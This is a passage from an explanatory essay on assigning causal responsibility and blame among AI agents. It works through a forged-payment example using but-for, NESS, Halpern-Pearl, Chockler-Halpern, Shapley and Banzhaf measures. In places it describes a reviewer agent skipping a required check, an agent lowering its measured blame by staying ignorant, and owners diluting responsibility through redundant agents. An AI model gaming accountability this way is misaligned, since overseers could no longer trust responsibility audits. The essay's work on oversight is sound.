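There is some evidence that such diagnoses lead to better agents. Deng and colleagues connected DeFA to Trace2Skill, a program that uses an agent's past runs to improve its written instructions. On 100 new spreadsheet tasks, the agents' accuracy was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's own failure analysis. In the best case, it rose from 63% to 78%. The experiment didn't compare naming one error with naming several, so it supports only the claim that a single diagnosis is useful.

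Wang and colleagues say that DCFA is meant for diagnosis, not for automated judgment or accountability. They warn that people who rely on it without human oversight could misinterpret who was responsible. In the payment case, debugging stops when the task succeeds. Once the repaired monitor blocks the forged invoice, nothing prompts the engineer to investigate reviewer A's skipped check, so the next forgery that the monitor misses will go through.

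## Which agents caused the outcome, and to what degree

The overseer can ask whether each agent caused the loss, rather than look for one responsible agent. Under the but-for test, the planner, the sender and the monitor each count as a cause. Neither reviewer does individually, because withholding one approval would not have prevented the loss, though withholding both would have.

*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a barrister who was aiming a gun at the police. He had wounds to the brain, heart and liver, any of which could have killed him. By the but-for test, none of the marksmen caused his death. People who investigate real cases don't accept this result, and the post-mortem listed all three wounds as causes. An inquest ruled that the marksmen had fired lawfully, so none was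 at fault even though all three had caused the death.

A defender of the test could describe the outcome more precisely, as a payment made with two approvals. If A had refused, the payment would have gone out with only one, so that exact event would not have happened. Lagnado and colleagues reply that such details often make no difference to the outcome people care about. In this case, the company would have lost 100,000 with either one approval or two.

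### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Legal scholars have proposed a broader test for such cases, called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described it, and Richard Wright later worked it out in detail. Under this test, as stated in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014), an event is a cause of an outcome if it belongs to a set of events that all occurred and that were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without that event.

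Reviewer A's approval passes this test. The planner's draft, A's approval, the sender's transfer and the monitor's failure to halt were together enough to produce the loss. Without A's approval, the rest of that set is not enough, because it contains no other approval. B did approve, but the test allows the overseer to leave B out. B was also a cause, because the same reasoning applies to a set with B's approval in place of A's. The other three agents belong to both sets, so all five caused the loss.

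The test's weak point is that it doesn't define "sufficient". In an example Halpern adapts from Wright, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots Pamela dead before the poison takes effect. Poisoning the tea and drinking it together seem sufficient for death, and drinking the tea would not be sufficient without the poison. The test therefore seems to count Claire as a cause of a death that David brought about.

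Wright answers that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect, which she was not. Halpern objects that the two original events are already sufficient without this condition, since Pamela dies whether or not she lives long enough for the poison to work. If the set needs this condition, it may also need to include that Pamela has no immunity and that nobody gave her an antidote, and it's unclear where the list should stop.

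The same problem arises if the payment system releases the money at the first approval and A approves before B. B's approval, the draft, the transfer and the missing halt still look like a sufficient set, although B's approval came too late to matter. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) restates the test with an explicit model of how events depend on each other, and gives conditions under which the restated test agrees with an earlier definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl.

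### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl, both computer scientists, published their definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. It starts with a causal model, which is a list of variables and a set of "structural equations" that show how each variable depends on others. In the payment case, there is one variable for what each agent does and one for the loss. Background conditions determine what the planner, the reviewers and the monitor do. The remaining equations are:

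sender sends = planner drafts and (A approves or B approves)

loss = sender sends and monitor does not halt

The equations run only from cause to effect. To find out what would have happened if the sender had refused, the overseer replaces the sender's equation with "does not send", which is called an intervention, then keeps the other equations and recomputes the outcome. The loss disappears, but the draft and the approvals stay the same because they don't depend on the sender.

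An action is a cause of an outcome if it meets four conditions:

1. The action and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a contingency, meaning a setting of some other variables, under which a different action would have prevented the outcome.
3. Under that contingency, the original action still leads to the outcome. This must hold even if the overseer makes only some of the changes in the contingency, and even if any of the remaining variables go back to their actual values.
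4. The cause includes nothing unnecessary. Dropping a match can be a cause of a forest fire, but dropping a match and sneezing can't.

For reviewer A, the contingency is that B refuses. The loss then occurs if A approves but not if A refuses, so A's approval is a cause. B's approval is a cause for the same reason. The planner, the sender and the monitor need no contingency, because they already pass the but-for test.

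The third condition limits which contingencies count. Suppose one guard loads a second guard's gun, but the second guard doesn't shoot. A third guard loads and shoots his own gun, and the prisoner dies. The 2001 version counts the first guard's loading as a cause of death, because the death would have depended on it if the second guard had shot and the third had not. The 2005 version also requires that the prisoner would still have died if the third guard had not shot and nothing else had changed. The prisoner would have survived in that case, so the loading is not a cause.

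The condition also deals with preemption. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so if hers had not. In a model with variables only for the two throws and the bottle, the throws play the same role, so both count as causes. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a variable for whether each rock hits the bottle. Billy's throw then fails the third condition and is not a cause. Whether the bottle shatters depends on his throw if Suzy doesn't throw, but the condition requires the bottle to shatter in that case even if Billy's rock doesn't hit it, as it didn't in reality. The bottle would stay whole. Suzy's throw meets all four conditions, so it is a cause.

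If the payment system releases the money at the first approval, the overseer needs a similar variable for which approval triggered the release. Halpern points out that identifying which of two potential causes was the actual one requires some fact that would have been different if the other had been the cause, such as the side on which a bullet entered in a shooting. A log that records only that A and B both approved isn't enough to identify which approval released the money.

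*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) made the definition simpler and stricter. The overseer may now hold other variables only at the values they actually had, and so may no longer imagine that B refused, because B didn't. Suzy's throw is still a cause, because if we hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, the bottle would have survived without her throw.

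Reviewer A's approval is no longer a cause by itself, because A's refusal would not have stopped the payment, whichever actual facts about the case are held fixed. The two approvals together are a cause, and each is "part of" it. If the company had required both approvals, each would have been a cause by itself. The earlier versions don't capture this difference, because they count each approval as a cause under either rule.

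The 2015 version also avoids some strange results. If a candidate wins an election 17–2, the earlier versions don't count the two people who voted against her as causes of her victory. But if there is also a third candidate who gets no votes, the earlier versions do count them, because the overseer may imagine eight of her supporters switching to him. If one of the two opposing voters then switched to him as well, he would tie with her. Under the 2015 version, the losing side's voters are not causes in either election.

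### Degrees of responsibility

All these refinements leave the overseer with five agents that caused the loss or were part of a cause. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a measure of how close each action was to being decisive:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

An action's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on the action. An action that was not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins 11–0, five voters would have to switch sides before any remaining supporter's vote became decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive and has degree 1.

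In the payment case, the planner, the sender and the monitor each have degree 1. Reviewer A's approval would be decisive only if B refused, so k is 1 and A's degree is 1/2. B's degree is also 1/2.

| Agent | But-for cause | NESS cause | Halpern–Pearl, 2005 | Halpern–Pearl, 2015 | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Yes | Yes | Cause | Cause | 1 |
| Reviewer A | No | Yes | Cause | Part of a cause | 1/2 |
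| Reviewer B | No | Yes | Cause | Part of a cause | 1/2 |
| Sender | Yes | Yes | Cause | Cause | 1 |
| Monitor | Yes | Yes | Cause | Cause | 1 |

These degrees add up to 4, so they are not shares of a fixed total. The overseer can still use them to identify the agents for which changing that one agent would have prevented this loss, since those are the agents with degree 1.

Degrees of responsibility are a poor guide to who did wrong. The planner followed its instructions, yet its degree is twice that of reviewer A, which skipped a required check. Reviewer A has the same degree as reviewer B, which did its job. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of the measure, and suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

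### Degrees of blame

The degree of responsibility depends on what actually happened, including things an agent could not have known. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame takes account of what the agent believed before it acted. For each situation the agent considered possible, the overseer works out the degree of responsibility the action would have in that situation, multiplies it by the probability the agent gave to the situation, and adds up the results:

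degree of blame = sum over situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

In one example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets and the other nine hold blanks, but no marksman knows who has the live bullets. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks every rifle is equally likely to hold the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

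Suppose reviewer A thought B was 90% likely to approve the forged invoice. If B approves, A's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If B refuses, A's approval is decisive and A's degree of responsibility is 1. A's degree of blame is therefore 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55.

This calculation assumes that A knew the invoice was forged and expected the other agents to act as they did. But A never checked, so it may have believed that only one invoice in 1,000 was forged. Its degree of blame would then be 0.55 × 0.001, or 0.00055. Under this measure, A could reduce its blame by not finding out whether the invoice was genuine.

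To avoid this, the overseer can use the beliefs A should have had. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. If the patient dies, the doctor's degree of blame is 0 relative to what he believed, but high relative to what he would have believed if he had known the medical literature and measured the patient's blood pressure. A bank-detail check would have shown A that the invoice was forged, so A's degree of blame returns to 0.55. B's own check could not have exposed the forgery. If B also thought that one invoice in 1,000 was forged, its degree of blame is at most 0.001.

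The degree of blame can therefore distinguish the careless reviewer from the careful one, which the degree of responsibility can't. But what A should have believed depends on what the company required A to check, so the causal model doesn't determine it.

Actual beliefs are also difficult to establish, and they can be wrong. A marksman who is certain that his rifle holds blanks has a degree of blame of 0 even if he fires the fatal shot. An overseer of an AI agent could use past records instead of the agent's own account. If B had approved 90% of comparable drafts, A could reasonably have estimated a 90% chance that B would approve this one.

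### Adding more participants

A voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6 in an 11–0 election but only 1/501 in a 1001–0 election. This dilution is more of a problem with AI agents, because an operator can easily start more of them. If the company adds eight copies of reviewer A, and all of them approve the forged invoice without checking it, there are ten approvals and each original reviewer's degree falls from 1/2 to 1/10, even though A's conduct hasn't changed. This kind of dilution led Michael Zimmerman to hold everyone who pushes the boulder fully responsible.

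If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 under Chockler and Halpern's definition. They acknowledge that the law often treats such cases differently, citing a principle of American tort law that a defendant's responsibility does not decrease because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. If Billy has no money, the owner may be able to recover the full $100 from Suzy.

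The falling degrees make more sense as a measure of how much a system depends on each part. Chockler and Halpern suggest using them to assess fault tolerance, since the outcome depends entirely on a component with degree 1. When ten reviewers all approve, A's degree of 1/10 correctly reflects that nine others would have to refuse before correcting A could stop the payment. It does not show that A's carelessness is less serious when there are more reviewers.

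The measure can also stay the same when people might expect it to fall. The only voter in a 1–0 election and each winning voter in a 100–99 election have degree 1, although a winning voter in the larger election could fairly say that 99 others voted the same way. Chockler and Halpern mention work on a definition intended to separate such cases using the Shapley value, a method of dividing a total among participants.

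Halpern calls the 1/(k + 1) formula "admittedly a naive definition" and considers several alternatives. One is to halve the degree with each additional change needed, which would give each of the ten reviewers 1/512. Another is to weight the variables. Under one of Chockler and Halpern's weighted formulas, an overseer who gave A a weight of 3 and B a weight of 1 would assign them degrees of 3/4 and 1/4. The weights could reflect the greater importance of A's check, but somebody would have to choose and defend them.

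### Choosing the variables

Whether an action counts as a cause under the definition depends on which variables are in the model and which values they can take. Halpern discusses a case of Wright's in which one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, when 14 are enough to cause an injury. If the first defendant could only discharge 15 units or none, the second defendant's discharge is not a cause, because it never makes a difference. If the first could have discharged any amount, the second's discharge is a cause under the 2005 version, because had the first discharged 4 units, say, the injury would have depended on the second's 13.

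An extra field in the log can have the same effect. Suppose the payment system records whether a payment went out on A's approval alone, on B's alone or on both, and the overseer adds a variable for each possibility. The overseer can now hold fixed the fact that the payment did not go out on B's approval alone. With that fixed, A's refusal would have prevented the loss, because the payment could not have gone out on both approvals either. A's approval becomes a cause by itself under the 2015 version, and its degree of responsibility rises from 1/2 to 1, although nobody acted differently.

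The overseer could reject this calculation because it imagines an impossible situation, in which B approves, A refuses and the system ignores B's approval. Chockler and Halpern allow such situations to be excluded. In the rock-throwing example, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if one may assume that Billy throws accurately and still misses, and 1/2 if one may not. Halpern considers it a strength of the 2015 version that extra variables change the verdict, because including them shows that somebody cares how the outcome came about. That is reasonable when the overseer chooses the variables deliberately, but less reassuring when they are simply the ones a software developer decided to log.

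The problem is clearest with omissions. In another example, a hospital has 100 doctors, and the one assigned to Billy forgets to treat him. If the model has a variable for each doctor, all 100 failures to treat him are causes of his continued illness. Likewise, if the overseer includes every program that could have halted the forged payment, each is a but-for cause with degree 1, like the monitor.

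Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock deal with this by ranking situations by how normal they are. A contingency counts only if the resulting situation is at least as normal as what actually happened. Doctors normally treat only the patients assigned to them, so only Billy's own doctor is a cause. What counts as normal can depend on statistics, moral rules or agreed conventions.

In the payment case, this change leaves the monitor as the only cause, which is surprising because reviewer A also broke a rule. The monitor's omission remains a cause because halting the payment, as its rule required, would have been normal. The planner and the sender are no longer causes, because disobeying their instructions would have been abnormal. For A's approval to be a cause, the overseer must imagine that both reviewers refuse. A's refusal would be more normal than its approval, but B's would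 be less normal, because the invoice had passed B's check. The imagined situation is therefore neither more nor less normal than the actual one, so the definition doesn't allow it, and A's approval doesn't count as a cause.

An overseer could rank the situations differently and find that A is a cause after all. Halpern himself worries that normality gives the modeler too much freedom, since the right ranking can remove any cause. But he considers it an advantage that disputes about causation become disputes about models. If two overseers disagree about A, they can at least compare their variables and rankings to find out why.

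### Agents that react to each other

Suppose instead that B copies A's decision rather than deciding independently. If A had refused, B would have refused too, so A's approval is now a but-for cause and its degree of responsibility rises to 1. B's approval still has degree 1/2 under the 2005 version. Under the 2015 version it isn't part of a cause, because changing A's decision is enough to prevent the loss, so B gets less responsibility for copying A than for doing its own review. To calculate any of these degrees, the overseer has to know whether B saw A's decision and how B would have reacted to a different one.

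Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study this problem for agents that act over several steps. In the decision processes named in the title, each agent sees only part of the situation and chooses its actions according to a policy, a rule that links what it knows to what it does. They turn these processes into causal models by treating all the randomness in an episode as fixed background conditions, so that they can change one action and work out how the other agents would have responded.

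In one example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine, and an assassin watches and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. The 2015 definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death because, with the poison held fixed in the wine, an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard could not have changed the outcome.

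Ranking situations by normality doesn't help. It would be abnormal for the assassin to put the poison in the drink with the antidote, so the definition excludes the situations in which the victim survives. Nothing then counts as a cause of death, not even the poisoning.

A payment system could run into the same problem. If the monitor can watch only one of two payment routes and a forger can see which, the forger will use the other. The 2015 definition would count the monitor's choice of route as a cause of the loss, although the forger would have switched routes if the monitor had.

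Triantafyllou and colleagues add two conditions. Under the first, "counterfactual eligibility", an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined situation as in reality. Their example is an assassin who has two chances to poison a drink and always does so unless it already contains poison. He poisons it at the first chance and does nothing at the second. The victim survives only if both decisions change, so the but-for test counts doing nothing at the second chance as part of the cause of death. The new condition makes it a contingency rather than part of the cause, since the assassin did nothing only because he had already poisoned the drink.

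The other condition, "actual cause-witness minimality", requires that the cause and its contingency together contain nothing unnecessary. This rules out the bodyguard's choice as a cause, because it would qualify only if the overseer also fixes the assassin's action, and changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also found that an agent can lower its own degree of responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's measure. An assassin who would poison the drink only at the first chance has degree 1. One who would try again at the second chance has degree 1/2, because saving the victim takes two changes, so the more determined assassin counts as less responsible. Under their own measures, an agent's contingency actions don't count in its favour, and both assassins have degree 1. These measures also take a weighted average over all the causes of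 the outcome, in which a cause counts as 0 for an agent that had no part in it. Chockler and Halpern's measure uses only the cause that gives the agent its highest degree.

Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated a card game called Goofspiel to find out how often the existing definitions break the two conditions. Two teams of two players bid cards for prizes, and the team with the higher total bid wins each round. The agents on one team followed simple fixed policies, and their opponents played partly at random. The researchers analysed 250 games that the agents failed to win, 50 for each hand size from four to eight cards, and looked for the actions that caused these results.

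With six cards each, the two agents took 12 actions per game. In at least half of these games, the 2015 definition wrongly included two or more actions in a cause, and the but-for definition wrongly included three or more. The 2015 definition also typically produced 13 or more causes per game, and in most games at least four of them broke the minimality condition.

Correcting these errors changed the two agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of 50% to 112% in the most affected of the sampled games, depending on the method used to calculate them. These are maximums, so they don't show how large the effect usually is. Chockler and Halpern's measure was the most sensitive to violations of counterfactual eligibility, but correcting for minimality changed it in only one of the 250 games.

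The choice of measure also mattered when the causes stayed the same. In a five-card game that ended 0–0, Triantafyllou and colleagues found 19 combinations of a cause, an alternative action and a contingency. As their measures took more of this information into account, most of the responsibility moved from one agent to the other. Two overseers could therefore agree on the definition of a cause and still name different agents as the most responsible.

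In their simulation, Triantafyllou and colleagues also had advantages that an overseer of language-model agents would lack. They knew every agent's policy and all the random events, and they could search through every alternative action, although they considered only combinations of up to four. When agents behave randomly, several causal models can fit the same behaviour but imply different outcomes had the agents acted differently. The calculation also becomes much harder as the number of variables grows. An overseer can check all 32 combinations of actions for five payment agents, but cannot feasibly check every combination for a log with hundreds of steps.

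In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) translate a causal model into a game in which the agents choose their actions in order. They show that a group's actions caused an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy that would have avoided it if everyone else acted as the causal model predicts. In the original payment case, the two reviewers had such a strategy together, but neither had one alone. The condition about everyone else matters because an agent that can avoid an outcome when the others behave as expected may be unable to avoid it when they don't.

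### How people judge responsibility

People who have to accept an overseer's verdict may not judge responsibility by these formulas. According to Halpern, there is some experimental evidence that people use something like Chockler and Halpern's procedure, but later work suggests that they also consider how many ways an agent could have become decisive.

*Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) reports three experiments on how people assign responsibility in group tasks. Some group members were complements, so both had to succeed for the pair to contribute to the result. Others were substitutes, so one success was enough. In all three experiments, the number of ways a member could have become decisive affected how people assigned responsibility.

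Chockler and Halpern's measure uses only the smallest number of other decisions that would have to change to make an agent's decision decisive, not the number of ways this could happen. Suppose the company adds a reviewer, C, and blocks a payment only if A refuses and at least one of B and C also refuses. All three approve the forged invoice. Each has degree of responsibility 1/2, because one other refusal would have made its decision decisive. For A, that refusal could have come from either B or C, but for B and C it could only have come from A. A measure that counted these possibilities would assign A more responsibility than B or C.

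Lagnado and colleagues propose a two-part model of people's judgments. Pivotality is whether the agent made a difference to the outcome, or how close it came to doing so. Criticality is how important people think the agent is to the outcome before anyone acts. They report that the model explains the results of earlier studies and that a new experiment varying both parts supports it.

Chockler and Halpern's measure covers only pivotality. Criticality depends on how the company set up the task. The planner and the sender were critical from the start, because no payment could go out without them. Each reviewer was less critical, because the rules required only one approval. If the rules had required two, people would presumably have considered each reviewer more important before either had looked at the invoice.

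The experiments show how people assign responsibility, not that an overseer should judge the same way. People may be too hard on the sender because its role is visible. But if the company tells its auditors that a careless reviewer and a careful one were each responsible to degree 1/2, it should also explain that the number measures only how close each approval came to being decisive.

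## Dividing responsibility into shares

Suppose the five payment agents have different owners, who have agreed to cover the loss of 100,000 between them. The agents' degrees of responsibility add up to 4, so the overseer can't use them directly to divide the loss. A responsibility share is an agent's part of a fixed total, so one agent's share can rise only if another's falls. Penalties and rewards may need a fixed total too. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes training teams of language-model agents on shares of the team's result.

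The simplest solution is to divide each degree by 4, which gives the planner, the sender and the monitor 0.25 each and the two reviewers 0.125 each. But a degree reflects only the easiest way an agent could have become decisive. Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025), in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, object that a component decisive in a single combination with three others then scores higher than a component decisive in hundreds of combinations with four others. They prefer a method that counts all combinations.

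### The Shapley value

That method is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns together. Imagine that the agents join one at a time, in some order. Each agent gets credit for the change that occurs when it joins, and its share is the average of this credit over all possible orders. As a formula, for n agents:

share of agent i = sum over all groups G without i of [ |G|! × (n − |G| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(G with i) − v(G) ]

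|G| is the number of agents in G, and v(G) is the value of the group. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of G come before i. The second is how much the group's value changes when i joins.

To use the formula, the overseer must define a group's value when some agents are absent. Let v(G) be 1 if the loss occurs when the members of G act as they actually did and every absent agent acts to prevent it, and 0 otherwise. In the payment case, a group has value 1 only if it contains the planner, the sender, the monitor and at least one reviewer.

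Five agents can join in 120 orders. Reviewer A makes the difference only if the planner, the sender and the monitor have already joined and B has not. This happens in six orders, so A's share is 6/120, or 0.05, and B's is the same. The other three agents each get 0.30, an equal share of the remaining 0.90. The sender's owner would therefore pay 30,000 for an agent that followed its instructions, while reviewer A's owner would pay 5,000 for one that skipped a required check.

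This is not a mistake in the calculation. Four properties together single out the Shapley value:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total.
- **Symmetry:** two agents that make the same difference to every group get equal shares.
- **Null player:** an agent that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if two separate outcomes are combined, each agent's share of the combination is the sum of its shares of the two.

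None of these conditions concerns duties. Symmetry even requires the overseer to assign the careless reviewer and the careful one equal shares, because their approvals had the same effect.

Adding agents changes the shares sharply. If eight copies of reviewer A also approve the invoice, each of the ten reviewers has a share of about 0.00035, and together they would pay about 350 of the 100,000. But if an owner splits an indispensable payment sender into two agents that must act in turn, their combined share rises from 0.30 to 0.47. Owners could therefore lower their bills by running many redundant agents and few indispensable ones.

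A variant called the Owen value reduces this problem by first dividing the total among groups of agents and then dividing each group's part among its members. If the overseer treats the reviewers as one group, they bear 0.25 together, whether there are two or ten of them. Somebody still has to decide which agents form a group.

### The Banzhaf index

The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in the 1960s to measure voting power, ignores the order in which agents join. It gives equal weight to every group that the other agents could form, and an agent's index is the fraction of those groups to which it makes the difference. In the payment case, the other four agents can form 16 groups, including the empty one. The planner, the sender and the monitor each make the difference to three of them, so each has an index of 3/16. Each reviewer makes the difference to only one, so its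 index is 1/16.

These numbers add up to 11/16, which would leave 31,250 of the loss unassigned. *Importance in systems with interval decisions* (2018) distinguishes this absolute index from a relative one, which divides each number by their sum. On the relative index, the planner, the sender and the monitor would bear 3/11 each and the reviewers 1/11 each.

A reviewer then bears a third as much as the planner, but under the Shapley value it bears only a sixth. No fact about the payment shows which ratio is right. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) chooses the Shapley value on the grounds that it is familiar and canonical. Friedenberg and Halpern also use it to divide a group's blame, and Audita's developers used it as a baseline in their tests.

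### Two cars on ice

In the payment case, a group of agents either brings about the loss or doesn't. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the method to outcomes that depend on chance. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a junction on a snowy road. If car 1 brakes, it has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop, and if car 2 brakes, its chance is 0.6. Neither car brakes, and they crash.

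The value of a group is now the probability of a crash if its members don't brake and the absent cars do everything they can to avoid one:

- If neither car brakes, a crash is certain, so the value is 1.
- If only car 2 brakes, the cars crash when it fails to stop, so the value for car 1 alone is 0.6.
- If only car 1 brakes, the value for car 2 alone is 0.2.
- If both brake, they crash only when both fail to stop, so the value for the empty group is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

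The cars could not have lowered the probability of a crash below 0.12, so Mu and Najib divide only the remaining 0.88, which they call the attributable value. If car 1 joins first, it raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.6, and if it joins second, from 0.2 to 1. Its share is the average of these increases, 0.48 and 0.80, which is 0.64. For car 2, the increases are 0.08 and 0.40, so its share is 0.24.

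Car 1 therefore bears nearly three times as much responsibility as car 2, although both did the same thing. Mu and Najib think this is reasonable because car 1 had a better chance of stopping. Braking would have cut the probability of a crash from 1 to 0.2 for car 1, but only to 0.6 for car 2. Someone who judges the cars only by their decisions at the junction might well agree.

But car 2's owner also decided to send it out on ice with bad brakes, and the calculation gives car 2 a smaller share because of them. If car 2 had no working brakes, its share would be 0 and car 1's would be 0.80. If its brakes were as good as car 1's, its share would double to 0.48. This matters more if agents plan ahead, as Mu and Najib intend when they subtract a multiple of each agent's share from its payoff and look for strategies that no agent would want to change. An owner who expected such penalties would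 have a reason not to repair the brakes.

The result depends on what the overseer assumes an absent car would have done. Mu and Najib assume that it would have braked as well as its own brakes allow. An overseer could instead imagine a properly maintained car in its place, with a 0.2 chance of failing to stop. Each car then bears 0.48 of a total of 0.96, and car 1's better brakes no longer count against it. If car 1 had to give way, the overseer could assume that an absent car 2 would not have braked. Car 1 would then bear the full attributable value of 0.80 and car 2 nothing. With the roles reversed, car 2 would bear the full value, which would be only 0.40.

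### What an absent agent would have done

The same choice, usually called the choice of baseline, changes the shares in the payment case even more:

| Assumption about an absent agent | Planner | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Sender | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It acts to prevent the loss | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| It is missing from the system | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0 |
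| It does what its duties require | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The monitor's share can be anything from nothing to everything, depending on what we assume in place of each agent's actual conduct. If we remove the monitor, the payment still goes through, so the monitor seems to have contributed nothing. Removal is therefore a poor baseline for omissions. If we instead assume that each agent did its duty, the planner and the sender behave as they actually did and get no share. Reviewer A would refuse, but B would still correctly approve, so A's share is also zero. The monitor then gets the whole share, because it would have halted the payment.

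Suppose B also should have checked the bank details and didn't. With duties as the baseline, the monitor bears 2/3 of the responsibility and each reviewer 1/6. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (2024) calculates the same shares in its own three-agent example. Under a duty baseline, agents that did their jobs bear no responsibility, but a careless agent can also bear none if another agent's correct action would have produced the same result.

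Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, tested how much the baseline matters for teams of language-model agents. They measured each agent's contribution to the team's success by removing the agent, replacing its language model or improving its instructions, and compared the results. On planning tasks in a Minecraft-based environment, removal concentrated the credit on a few agents when the team had a coordinator, because the team could hardly work without the coordinator. Changing the model or the instructions spread the credit more evenly. Lu and colleagues conclude that an agent's importance depends on the kind of change being tested.

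Each agent's share also depends on how success is measured. In a team of medical agents, ranking the agents by their contribution to correct diagnoses gave almost the reverse of their ranking for ethical reasoning. Replacing the language model used by three agents that contributed little to diagnosis raised the ethics score by four percentage points without reducing accuracy.

Describing the contested outcome more precisely also changes the shares. If the owners divide responsibility for "a loss through a payment that A approved", rather than for the loss, A becomes indispensable and its share rises from 0.05 to 0.25. This contradicts Mu and Najib's claim that, under their method, an agent's share never falls when an avoidable outcome is described more broadly. Their proof relies on every group's value being at least as high for the broader outcome, but the Shapley value depends on the differences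 between groups' values, which can still shrink.

Dividing responsibility among agents that react to each other requires a further assumption about how the others would have reacted. If A had refused, the planner might have accepted the refusal or sent the draft to a third reviewer. Baier and colleagues study this problem for software that moves from one state to another. For states that the failed run never reached, the optimistic version of their method assumes that the system would have tried to avoid the failure, and the pessimistic version assumes the opposite. When the system only has to avoid a bad state, the optimistic version gives every responsible part the same share, so only the pessimistic version can show that one part was more responsible than another.

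In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulate the agents' reactions instead of assuming the best or the worst. In one example, a clinician and an AI assistant fail to cure a simulated patient with sepsis. If the clinician had overruled the assistant at step 10, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. Of this effect, 45.6% comes from how the clinician and the assistant would have acted afterwards, and the Shapley value divides that part between them. The other 54.4% comes from changes in the patient's condition. The calculation again depends on knowing how each agent would have behaved.

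### When better behaviour brings more blame

An overseer who charges agents or their owners by share also has to consider how the charges will affect behaviour. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, ask which methods reward an agent for doing better. They measure a team's shortfall, the difference between the best result it could have achieved and the result it can expect from the way its agents behave. For each group, they also calculate how much its members could have improved the result if everyone else had behaved as before. Efficiency, symmetry and the null-player property carry over from the Shapley value, and they add five others:

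- **Validity:** the total blame is no more than the shortfall.
- **Rationality:** no group gets more blame than the improvement it could have made by itself.
- **Contribution monotonicity:** an agent's blame depends only on the differences it makes to groups, and doesn't fall when these differences grow.
- **Performance monotonicity:** if the other agents behave as before, an agent that improves the team's result doesn't get more blame.
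- **Blackstone consistency:** an agent doesn't get more blame merely because the overseer is unsure how the agents behave.

The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity, a result that goes back to a 1985 paper by H. Peyton Young. However, it violates rationality. In the payment case, it gives A a share of 0.05 even though A could not have reduced the loss by itself.

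It also violates performance monotonicity. The proof uses two agents that each choose action 0, 1 or 2. The team earns nothing if both choose 0. It earns 2 if both choose 2, or if one chooses 2 and the other 0. Every other combination earns 0.9.

1. Suppose both agents choose 0. The shortfall is 2, and either agent could have removed it by choosing 2. By symmetry and efficiency, each gets blame of 1.
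2. Now suppose the first agent chooses 1 instead, and the second still chooses 0. The team earns 0.9, so the shortfall falls to 1.1.
3. The second agent can no longer improve the result, since the team earns 0.9 whatever it does. It therefore gets no blame, and the first agent gets all 1.1.

The first agent has improved the team's result from 0 to 0.9, yet its blame has risen from 1 to 1.1. The increase makes some sense as an explanation, because only the first agent could have removed the remaining shortfall, but as a penalty it encourages the agent to return to the worse action. The proof does not use the Shapley formula, so the problem affects every method that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null-player property. An overseer who wants performance monotonicity has to give up one of the three.

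Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic give up efficiency. Their own method, "average participation", takes the improvement that each group could have made and divides it equally among the members that can make a difference to at least one group. An agent's blame is the average of what it receives over all groups. In the two-agent example, the first agent's blame falls from 1 to 0.73 when it does better, but a third of the shortfall is unassigned. The method guarantees performance monotonicity only when the change in behaviour leaves the same agents able to make a difference.

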